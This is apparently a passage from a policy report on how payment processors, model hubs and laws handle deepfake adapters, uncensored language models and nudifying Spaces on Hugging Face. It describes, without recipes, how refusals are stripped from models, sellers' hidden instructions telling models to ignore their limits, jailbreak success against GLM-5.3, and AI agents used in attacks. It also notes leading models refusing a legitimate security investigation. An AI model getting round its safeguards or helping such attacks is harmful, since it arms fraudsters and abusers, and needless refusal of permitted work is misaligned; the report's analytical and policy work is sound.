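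The evidence from forums is weaker. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make fake nudes, found a brief rise in the sharing of adapters and other tools on 4chan in July and August 2025 and suggests that Civitai's ban may have caused it. That is possible, but the rise came two months after the ban and did not last. The study's monthly count of image requests begins on June 9, 2025, also after the ban, so it cannot show whether the ban sent more people to the forum.

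### Did fewer models remain available?

Total public availability probably fell, at least at first. It would have stayed level only if the archivists had re-uploaded ten times as many models as 404 Media found. But they may have saved far more than 404 Media found. About 324 of the Hugging Face collections held over 100 files each, or more than 32,000 files in total. Many must be duplicates, since two collections held the same 9,982 files, and many others may be harmless. Nobody has published a count of models of real people across all hubs before and after the ban.

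Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on the eight hubs in 2026, a total they describe as a lower bound. They searched for 99 keywords based on the hubs' rules, which would usually miss an adapter whose page gave only a person's name, or no name at all. Comparing their count with the 50,000 deletions may therefore exaggerate the decline in such models.

It is clearer that the models became harder to find. Before the ban, a curious person could search for a name on a popular site, see sample pictures and download the adapter. Afterwards that person had to know that an archive existed and trust an unlabelled file. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get past them. The forum study offers some indirect support, because it suggests that not everyone who wants a fake nude has the tools or a willing helper. Three-quarters of the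 requests for resources on 4chan were for tools to make images independently, and most people who asked others for a finished image did not get one.

The ban could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. It helped the people depicted mainly because fewer strangers would come across the adapters in future.

### Hubs with no card payments to lose

Card companies had power over Civitai because it took card payments, depended on that income, and had a large adult business that processors considered risky. A hub that lacks even one of these traits is harder for them to influence.

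An archive that sells nothing takes no card payments, so card companies can't pressure it by cutting them off. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied publishes no content rules and stores many of its files on Hugging Face for free. Its weak points are its web host, its domain name and the accounts on Hugging Face. Private chat groups and file-sharing between home computers have even fewer weak points.

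Hugging Face takes card payments, but it is worth billions of dollars and earns its money mainly from businesses and developers. A processor that dropped it over a few thousand unlabelled files would lose a valuable customer, and processors have less reason to look for such files on a site that is not known for pornography. There is no public sign that card companies have pressed Hugging Face to remove the files. Pressure from corporate customers or a legal duty would probably have more effect.

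Chinese hubs can rely on domestic payment systems, so Visa and Mastercard have little influence over them, but this does not make them permissive. Alibaba's ModelScope had only 20 of the nearly 24,000 models in Wang and colleagues' data, and China's strict controls on pornography are a likely reason.

If Civitai's adult site is funded entirely by cryptocurrency, card companies have already used their main sanction against it and have little left to threaten. Civitai banned models of real people to get card payments back. On a site that doesn't take cards, the ban depends on the law, the company's other suppliers and its own willingness to enforce it.

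### Lawful speech and private rules

Many people who want deepfakes of real people removed still object to card companies making that decision. A few companies handle most online payments, and a website that loses their services may not survive. These companies can drop a website without a court order, a public rule or a hearing. Civitai had only days to prepare and never publicly named the processor that dropped it. Its users had no contract with the processor and nobody to complain to.

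Payment companies regularly put the same pressure on lawful material. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that the subscription site Fansly banned most content about furries, fans of animal characters with human traits, because processors had classed some of it as simulated bestiality. The payment company Stripe dropped WishTender, a gift-list service popular with sex workers, over what WishTender called an "unexpected policy change", according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said that Stripe had banned them. A spokesman complained to 404 Media that Stripe was profiting from AI services that exploited the same workers' images.

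Processors have an incentive to be overcautious. Suppose a hypothetical site brings its processor $300,000 a year in fees, and the processor sees a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost it $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the fees, so the processor drops the site. This calculation leaves out whether the site's content is lawful and how much its users value it. A site can lower the risk by being more careful, but banning a whole category may be cheaper than examining each file.

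One reply is that models of real people differ from the other cases because they hurt identifiable victims. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises payment processors for their campaign against adult games, but notes that people had used the Civitai models to make sexual images of others without consent. That harm is a good defence of the May ban, but it does not justify the April bans on fetishes involving invented characters, or Tensor.Art's restriction on all pornography, which came from the same source.

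Even the May ban removed some lawful work. The models that reappeared on Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin, which could be used for satire, and some people make adapters of themselves. An exception for people who consent would be fairer but hard to enforce. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which the customer claimed the pictures would be of himself or his wife, and the site had no way to check. A ban on all real faces removes the need to check consent, but it also blocks honest users.

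Defenders of the processors can also say that nobody else had acted. Journalists had documented deepfakes on Civitai since 2023, its voluntary rules had failed, and tens of thousands of models remained until its income was at risk. This explains why campaigners turned to card companies, but it also supports the case for better law. A legislature could define the prohibited material, for instance as models made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and require processors to give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before they cut off a site for anything else. Processors could still refuse business they thought fraudulent. Such a law would protect lawful adult sites and give the women depicted a claim that did not depend on a payment company's fear of bad publicity.

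## Language models with their refusals removed

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests to write malware or a convincing scam email. Instead of adding a celebrity's face to a model, some hobbyists remove these refusals from a language model. The result is called an uncensored model. Its maker usually gives it away on Hugging Face, which is less exposed to pressure from card companies than Civitai was.

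### How a model loses its refusals

Developers teach refusal late in training by rewarding the model for turning down dangerous requests. When a company publishes the model's weights, the trained refusals are included, but any filters on the company's servers are not. Anyone who has the weights can then remove the refusals by further training or by editing the weights. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer, reports that the editing became possible in 2024, when the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request.

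Neither approach adds knowledge or skills to the model. A small model that writes poor code will still write poor malware once its refusals are removed, and it still can't explain topics that its developer kept out of the training data.

### From 89 a month to 338

The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 originals, meaning models whose makers removed the refusals themselves. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies of such models, several hundred merges, and 178 datasets for training refusals away. At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, and 61% of them published only one.

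The editing approach required a good understanding of how language models work internally until a free tool automated it in late 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Average output rose from about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release to about 338 in the four and a half months after.

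The tool does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole later period, people using other techniques made about

338 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 155

originals a month, well above the earlier 89. Some of the 155 may also be the tool's work, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them. The tool does seem to have kept people interested. Just under half of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

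People who make uncensored models mostly start with whatever base models are popular. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. A rule that bound only American and European developers would now miss about half of new uploads.

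To see what people build with these models, the company also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

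Few of these applications seem to have attracted much interest. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The presence of an application's code on GitHub also doesn't show that anyone has used it against a victim.

### How good the counts are

An AI model, GPT-5, did all the sorting in a single pass, and 10a Labs never checked its labels against human ones. The effect could be large for the malicious applications. Suppose GPT-5 caught every malicious application but also mislabelled one in ten of the others. If M is the true number, then

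M + 0.1 × (1,643 − M) = 411,

which gives an M of about 274, a third fewer than reported. If GPT-5 missed some malicious applications, the true number would be higher. Nobody knows either error rate. The company also counted pages on Hugging Face, not distinct sets of weights, and did not search other model hubs or private collections.

Two earlier studies also found large numbers of uncensored models. One of them, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), as 10a Labs summarises it, profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. They still refused about a quarter, so the "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. The compliance rate also measures only whether models were willing to answer, and their instructions may be wrong or useless.

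Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models by a different method. They mapped the family ties among 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them, then inferred which models lacked safeguards by looking at their relatives. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on a dataset of harmful answers is probably uncensored too. They then tested a random 84 of the 11,598, and all were uncensored. When n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 3.6%, or roughly 400 models.

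That is a much better check than a single unverified pass, but Lin and colleagues use a wider definition that includes base models that never learned to refuse. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model. Most of those downloads probably came from developers who wanted a blank starting point, so they are poor evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed. The list also mixes originals with compressed copies, which is another reason it is so much longer than the 3,471.

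### Redistributors as the narrow point

Most people who use an uncensored model run a compressed copy, usually one that a redistributor has prepared. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors of these models, and only 24% of the models' makers also prepared compressed copies. Three redistributors produced 52% of the 8,164 copies. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussions on its request page.

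This concentration makes redistributors an appealing target. Pursuing the makers means finding more than a thousand people, most of whom have published only one model and may never publish another. If the three largest redistributors and all their copies disappeared, and nobody replaced them, about 3,960 copies would remain, or 1.1 per original instead of 2.4.

But someone else would probably replace these accounts, since compression is routine and they lead because they have automated it, not because they know something others don't. One of the three, responsible for 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models survive elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

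Removing a redistributor would also remove a lot of harmless work. Another of the three redistributors has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored. That is 1.4%, but 10a Labs gives the share as 6%, so its figures for how much each redistributor specialises in uncensored models may be unreliable. Deleting that account would hurt thousands of people who wanted a smaller copy of an ordinary chatbot.

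The law places few obligations on redistributors. They don't train models, and those who don't charge or run a business fall outside rules that apply only to commercial activity, just as hobbyist modifiers do. A hub can remove their files if it decides that the files break its terms.

The libraries people install models from may be a better place to intervene than the redistributors. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is available by default in Ollama's own library.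 The timing is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers pick what is easy to install.

### The Venice.ai commission

Commercial and volunteer work are hard to separate here. Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including ordinary ones from the large developers. It commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the model family just mentioned, whom 10a Labs describes as a producer with hobbyist origins. The creator started from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. Venice reported that the new model refused 2.2% of requests.

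Volunteers then published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face, as they do with any popular release. Some of them also redistribute hobbyists' models. On GitHub, 77 projects use either Venice's paid service or the commissioned model, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a well-known criminal chatbot. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words) for its own uncensored chatbot. It also sells access to a model whose refusals somebody removed with the automated tool.

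The EU's AI Act still covers Venice when it commissions the work from a hobbyist, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed by someone else and markets it under its own name. Venice would be the provider of its chatbot in Europe, even if a short fine-tune is too small to count as a new general-purpose model. App stores, card companies and courts can also find Venice, but none of them could recall the 73 versions, which would keep working if Venice closed.

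Lin and colleagues identified 188 AI websites through public directories of AI tools, and 52 of them ran on uncensored models. One site for erotic role-play reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month, so its monthly revenue would be at most about $280,000. At least a quarter of the open models behind these sites were used in breach of their licences. A hobbyist who forbids commercial use can in principle sue for breach of licence, but few hobbyists can afford to.

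### What a strong model can do without refusals

Most uncensored models are small. Among the uploads that 10a Labs counted, the most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Concern in 2026 has centred on a far larger model, GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI published after that count ended.

Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A researcher at Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.AI also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but those protect only Z.AI's own service.

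Anthropic tested the published model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. In one test, the model had to build a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the detailed results. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 12% would be about three percentage points, so the gap between the two models may be due to chance. On a harder test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

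Known bugs usually have fixes, so exploits for them mainly threaten people who haven't updated their software. More worryingly, GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The model worked for a day, and the Anthropic researcher running it gave it less than an hour of attention.

Attackers may hardly need an uncensored version of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests without changing the weights. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals, a process Vonk says costs about $1,200. In a separate set of tests, the altered model complied with every harmful request. If the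 two sets of tests are comparable, removing the refusals raised compliance by 0 to 36 percentage points compared with the simple techniques. The gain may matter more for an automated attack, where one refusal can halt a long chain of steps, than for a person who can rephrase a question and try again.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. But other testers found similar strengths. Irregular, an AI security research firm, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though behind the leading closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)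 had already found in July 2026 that the unmodified version of GLM-5.2 released by Z.AI would help develop exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders now have less time to find and fix flaws before the ability spreads.

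GLM-5.3 is too large for most hobbyists' computers. Its 320 billion weights fill about 160 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Holding them would take at least seven of the 24-gigabyte graphics cards on which people train adapters. A criminal group could rent the equipment. But the existence of thousands of uncensored models does not mean that thousands are as capable as GLM-5.3, the strongest of them.

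By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. A few makers openly advertise their models for attacks, and one claims to have tested a version of GLM-5.3 by having it write working ransomware. These claims come from the uploaders themselves, who compete for downloads. Some uploads use the "uncensored" label to lure people into downloading malware. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public models on the hub in November found five that carried malware, including two labelled uncensored. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and one copy remained available through Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

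### What attackers have actually run

The best-documented attacks involved commercial models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on accounts it closed for fraud, hacking and propaganda. In October 2025 it concluded that most of these users were speeding up old methods rather than gaining new abilities.

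Security firms find a wider mix of models, both closed and open-weight. In June 2025 Cato Networks examined two hacking chatbots sold through Telegram. One passed its customers' requests to xAI's closed model Grok, and the other ran on an open-weight model from Mistral. In both, the sellers had added hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its usual limits. Google reported in November 2025 that malware used by Russian military hackers in Ukraine had generated its commands with an open-weight Alibaba model. The hackers used the ordinary version, hosted on Hugging Face's servers, and their requests were too innocuous to trigger a refusal.

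ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security firm JFrog uncovered in November 2026, in which an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published fake models that stole passwords. JFrog could identify the agent's model because the agent tested the first fake on its own machine and so posted its operator's secrets online. Investigators rarely get such evidence. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig announced what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack (Fortune, 2026), but identifying an attack as the work of an AI agent does not establish whose model the agent used.

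Security firms can also misread what they find. In August 2025 ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran an open-weight OpenAI model on the victim's network. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

The few police cases with a named model involve ChatGPT. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three teenagers who had allegedly used it to improve a program for breaking into mobile phone accounts. A month earlier, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked it about explosives. These cases are weak evidence about skilled criminals, who are harder to catch.

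Evidence that criminals use uncensored models comes mainly from what they sell and discuss. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to these models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots that others rent out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

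This shows interest and some trade, but 32 listings is few, and none of them is an attack with a known victim. Lin and colleagues also count erotic role-play and storytelling among the four kinds of cybercrime they study. Some of that material sexualises children, which is illegal in many countries, but much of the rest is lawful fiction for adults. Their count of hundreds of "malicious" applications therefore overstates the number of tools for crime in the ordinary sense.

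### Why local models seldom appear in threat reports

AI companies learn of misuse from their own logs. Anthropic can catch an extortionist who uses Claude, but nobody receives a log when the extortionist runs an uncensored model on a rented machine. Company reports would therefore show no criminal use of local models even if most criminals had switched to them.

Security firms and police can see more because they recover malware and seize computers, but they also detect the use of commercial services more easily. Malware that calls a company's model has to contact that company, and often contains an account key. The text of a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it.

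The size of this bias can be estimated with a simple model. Let s be the true share of AI-assisted attackers who run local models. Suppose investigators identify the AI model in a fraction a of attacks that used commercial services and a fraction b of attacks that used local ones. Local models will then make up

sb / (sb + (1 − s)a)

of the identified cases. The table takes invented values of 20% for a and 1% for b.

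| True share of attackers running local models | Share among identified cases |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 31% |

With these values, if attackers were evenly divided, one would expect 19 of every 20 known cases to involve commercial models. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate the true share from the known cases.

There are other reasons to think that commercial models dominated in 2025. They were better at hacking than open ones, they needed no equipment, and criminals could often talk them into helping. Those advantages have since shrunk, as the gap in ability has narrowed and large companies now block more security questions. A criminal who meets more refusals from a commercial service has more reason to try an open model, and company reports would not cover that use. A fall in reported misuse of commercial models could therefore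 reflect less crime or a move to open models.

In the documented attacks, criminals used commercial and ordinary open-weight models, while hobbyists' uncensored models appear in criminal services and conversations. This is reason to doubt that hobbyists have caused a large part of AI-assisted crime so far. It is a poor guide to the next few years, because the strongest open models have only recently become able to build exploits without help.

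### The makers' case

People who remove refusals generally call them censorship. "It turns a model into an answering machine," the developer of the automated tool told Stokel-Walker. He claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He is not neutral, and he can't see what people do with the tool once they have it, but three-quarters of the applications on GitHub had no plainly malicious purpose, which is consistent with his claim.

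The creator whom Venice later hired made a broader case for removing refusals in a 2023 essay. He argued that refusals get in the way of fiction, because a novel may need characters who do terrible things, and that they impose one country's morals on users everywhere. His main argument was about ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, comparing the model to a toaster and a knife. The comparison works well for a novelist with a private manuscript but less well for someone who uses the model to defraud a stranger, since the law restricts what people do even with knives they own. Supporters can reply that the law should then punish the fraud rather than restrict the model, which is reasonable as long as police can find the fraudster.

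The best practical argument for removing refusals comes from security work. Looking for flaws to fix is much like looking for flaws to exploit, so a cautious model may refuse to do either. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its systems by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Leading American models declined to examine the evidence, so its engineers used GLM-5.2 instead, according to TechRadar. Z.AI similarly argues for open release because small security teams need tools they can run themselves.

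But GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model, and it did the job with its refusals in place. The incident supports better-judged refusals, or special access for people who can show that they defend computer systems, as much as it supports removing refusals. One drawback of special access is that a large company can register as a trusted defender more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software.

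Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals find unrestricted models useful and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he objects to offering the finished product to everyone, because that also equips people who would not have managed to remove the safeguards alone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, 何 reports.

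Arditi, whose research helped make the editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like users to be able to loosen particular restrictions without removing them all, as a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits. A developer could build such a model today, and it would suit the novelist and the security tester, but users could still remove the remaining restrictions.

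## Hugging Face and the duties of model hubs

Hugging Face stores uncensored language models and many of the adapters that Civitai deleted. It also lets visitors run models in a web browser. A member uploads a small program, called a Space, and anyone can then use it without owning a graphics card or knowing how the model works. In July 2026 the hub had 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. That month AI Forensics, the non-profit that later traced the disguised pet-portrait apps, published a study of how easily people could use Spaces to undress someone in a photograph.

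### Three tests with different denominators

In the first of three tests in *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) listed the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, up to 100 per category, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for sexual content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photograph. According to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the test covered nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 had a filter. The language model may have misread some of the code or missed filters on outside services that the Spaces rely on.

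The second test covered the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it once, without trying to trick it, to show her topless. Seven complied. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, describes these as the nine most-used tools, but the hub's relevance ranking is not a count of users. The researchers tested the models, not the Spaces, so a filter in a Space might have stopped some of the pictures, though the first test suggests that few Spaces had one.

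For the third test, AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| Finding | Share | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% | All submissions | 789 |
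| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
| Women among those people | 95% | Requests to undress or sexualise | 622 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| Recognisable public figures | 3.6% | All submissions | 39 |

Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* gives the 83% as a share of all requests, which would be 897 requests instead of 655. The 83% applies to only 73% of requests, so the correct share of the total is 61%. The figure for minors is less certain, because it works out to 4.9% of all requests but AI Forensics put it at "up to 4.5%" in a follow-up note.

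Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as adult tools. That is doubtful, since ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests, which gives people who want fake nudes a reason to try a site without filters, while people who want to remove a background can use any editor. The error message may also have led some users to reword and resubmit their requests. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they don't know how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. The test is weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general, but it shows that a free image editor with no filter can attract hundreds of these requests within days.

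### The company's policy and its reply

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, but the company has enforced its policy inconsistently. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. The company removed only some of those the reporter pointed out. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down a model of the Chinese president, citing a rule against impersonation, while very similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Journalists chose these cases, so they may not be representative, but they suggest that the company acts on individual complaints more than it searches for violations.

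AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication. According to Hassan's letter, the company told WIRED that some developers of image-editing tools had a "gap" in their safeguards and that it was working on the problem. It also said it lacked the technical means to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. Hassan asked the company to explain by August 20 why it could not do this, and to say how many Spaces it had identified and removed. No reply appears to be public.

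Hugging Face has a point about filtering. A Space can contain almost any code, so requests and images don't all pass through one place in one format. But *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) found that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending used Gradio, a free toolkit that normally lets another program send requests to a Space automatically. The company could therefore test most of the popular ones from outside, even if it can't filter everything that passes through them.

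### Storing, ranking and running

A hub stores files, helps people find them and sometimes runs them. It can intervene at each of these points, with different results.

Deleting a file from a hub does not affect copies already made. A hub can also keep a file but remove it from search results and lists of popular models, without deciding whether it is illegal. A person with the exact address could still reach the hidden file, but a newcomer would have more trouble finding it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a simple search for Spaces with an adult tag led to undressing tools. They also found posts that listed the prices of competing undressing services and scored them on how well they preserved the victim's face.

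A hub has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own computers. Visitors to a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, don't receive the model's weights, so they lose the tool when the company switches the Space off. Hugging Face also pays for much of the computing, and could make a safety filter a condition of free use. Someone with a graphics card could still download the underlying model and run it at home.

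### What a host has to remove in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal material that a user stores if it does not know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Every host must offer an easy way to report content. A host is treated as knowing about reported material if a careful company could recognise from the report that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Governments may not order hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host does not lose its protection just because it voluntarily searches for illegal material.

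The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, which is broad enough to cover a model file. If the hobbyist's adapter breaches the GDPR because it exploits the neighbour's photographs, the neighbour can report the adapter even if the hobbyist charged nothing. Proving the breach to a moderator at the hub is difficult. Sexual sample pictures on the page would make the report convincing, but if the page shows only clothed portraits, the moderator has to take the neighbour's word that the face is theirs and that they never agreed. In comments on the DSA's reporting rules, Hugging Face (2023) objected to making companies decide whether material is "technically illegal", partly because the answer differs between EU countries.

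A host does not lose its protection from liability merely by ranking content. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that YouTube's automatic indexing, search and recommendations did not show that it knew of particular illegal videos. Running a model is harder to classify. In a Space that makes fake nudes, one user supplies the program, another supplies the photograph, and Hugging Face's computer generates the image. The DSA protects the storage of information that users provide, and no court appears to have decided whether that includes a picture produced by the host's own machine.

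Data protection law may also weaken the protection for stored files. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case about Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classified advertising site. An anonymous user had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The Court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for her data and should have identified such advertisements and checked the advertiser's identity before publishing them. It also held that Russmedia could not use the host's protection to avoid these duties. The neighbour could argue that a hub should do the same for sexual adapters. The hub would reply that Russmedia's terms let it use the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and that an adapter with an uninformative name doesn't reveal whose face it reproduces.

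The DSA also has a commercial trigger, since it applies to services "normally provided for remuneration", which includes sites funded by advertising. A volunteer-run archive with no income may fall outside it. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover must still handle reports, but they are exempt from some further duties, such as suspending users who repeatedly post plainly illegal material. Hugging Face, with revenue of about $150 million a year, is too big for that exemption.

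### Not large enough for Brussels

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including the risk of gender-based violence, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that online platforms had to publish their EU user numbers by February 2023 so that regulators could see which ones qualified.

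No model hub is known to have qualified. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, but that figure doesn't show whether it qualifies, because the DSA also counts visitors without accounts. Civitai's 12 million monthly visitors in late 2024 would have been too few even if all of them had lived in the EU.

The threshold also determines who supervises a hub. The European Commission enforces the duties of very large platforms, while smaller ones mostly answer to a regulator in the country of their main European office. Hugging Face has a company in Paris, so its regulator is probably Arcom, the French authority for broadcasting and online platforms. Loupia reports that after the AI Forensics study, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission, to Arcom and to Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. The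 referral to Arcom may matter most.

Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining the findings. But the Commission sent its December 2 requests to Apple, Google and Meta, according to Benton (2026) in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. All three run very large platforms. Stan (2026) had warned in July, in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools on the hub.

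Before the EU adopted the ban, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argued that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to secure a degree of compliance (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). Her argument is stronger for the largest platforms than for hubs. A hub has no general duty to look for risks, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9 million at Hugging Face's current revenue.

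### American and British removal laws

The US Take It Down Act gives victims a much simpler right. Since May 19, 2026, a website that mainly hosts users' content must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. AI-made images count if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and, unusually, can enforce it against non-profit organisations, so charging nothing doesn't exempt a volunteer archive.

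The Act covers images, though, and an adapter is not obviously an image. Its definition refers to an older federal law under which a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". The neighbour's lawyer could argue that this describes an adapter, but a court would probably disagree. A picture file converts into one particular picture, whereas an adapter produces nothing until someone combines it with a base model and describes a scene. The Act's test also depends on how a fake looks "when viewed as a whole", and nobody can view a table of weights that way.

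Hugging Face lets creators put sample pictures on a model's page, and a realistic nude sample of the neighbour would fall under the Act. The hub could comply by deleting the sample and leaving up the adapter that made it. The Act may also not cover a fake nude that a Space shows only to the person who requested it, because the hub has arguably not published it.

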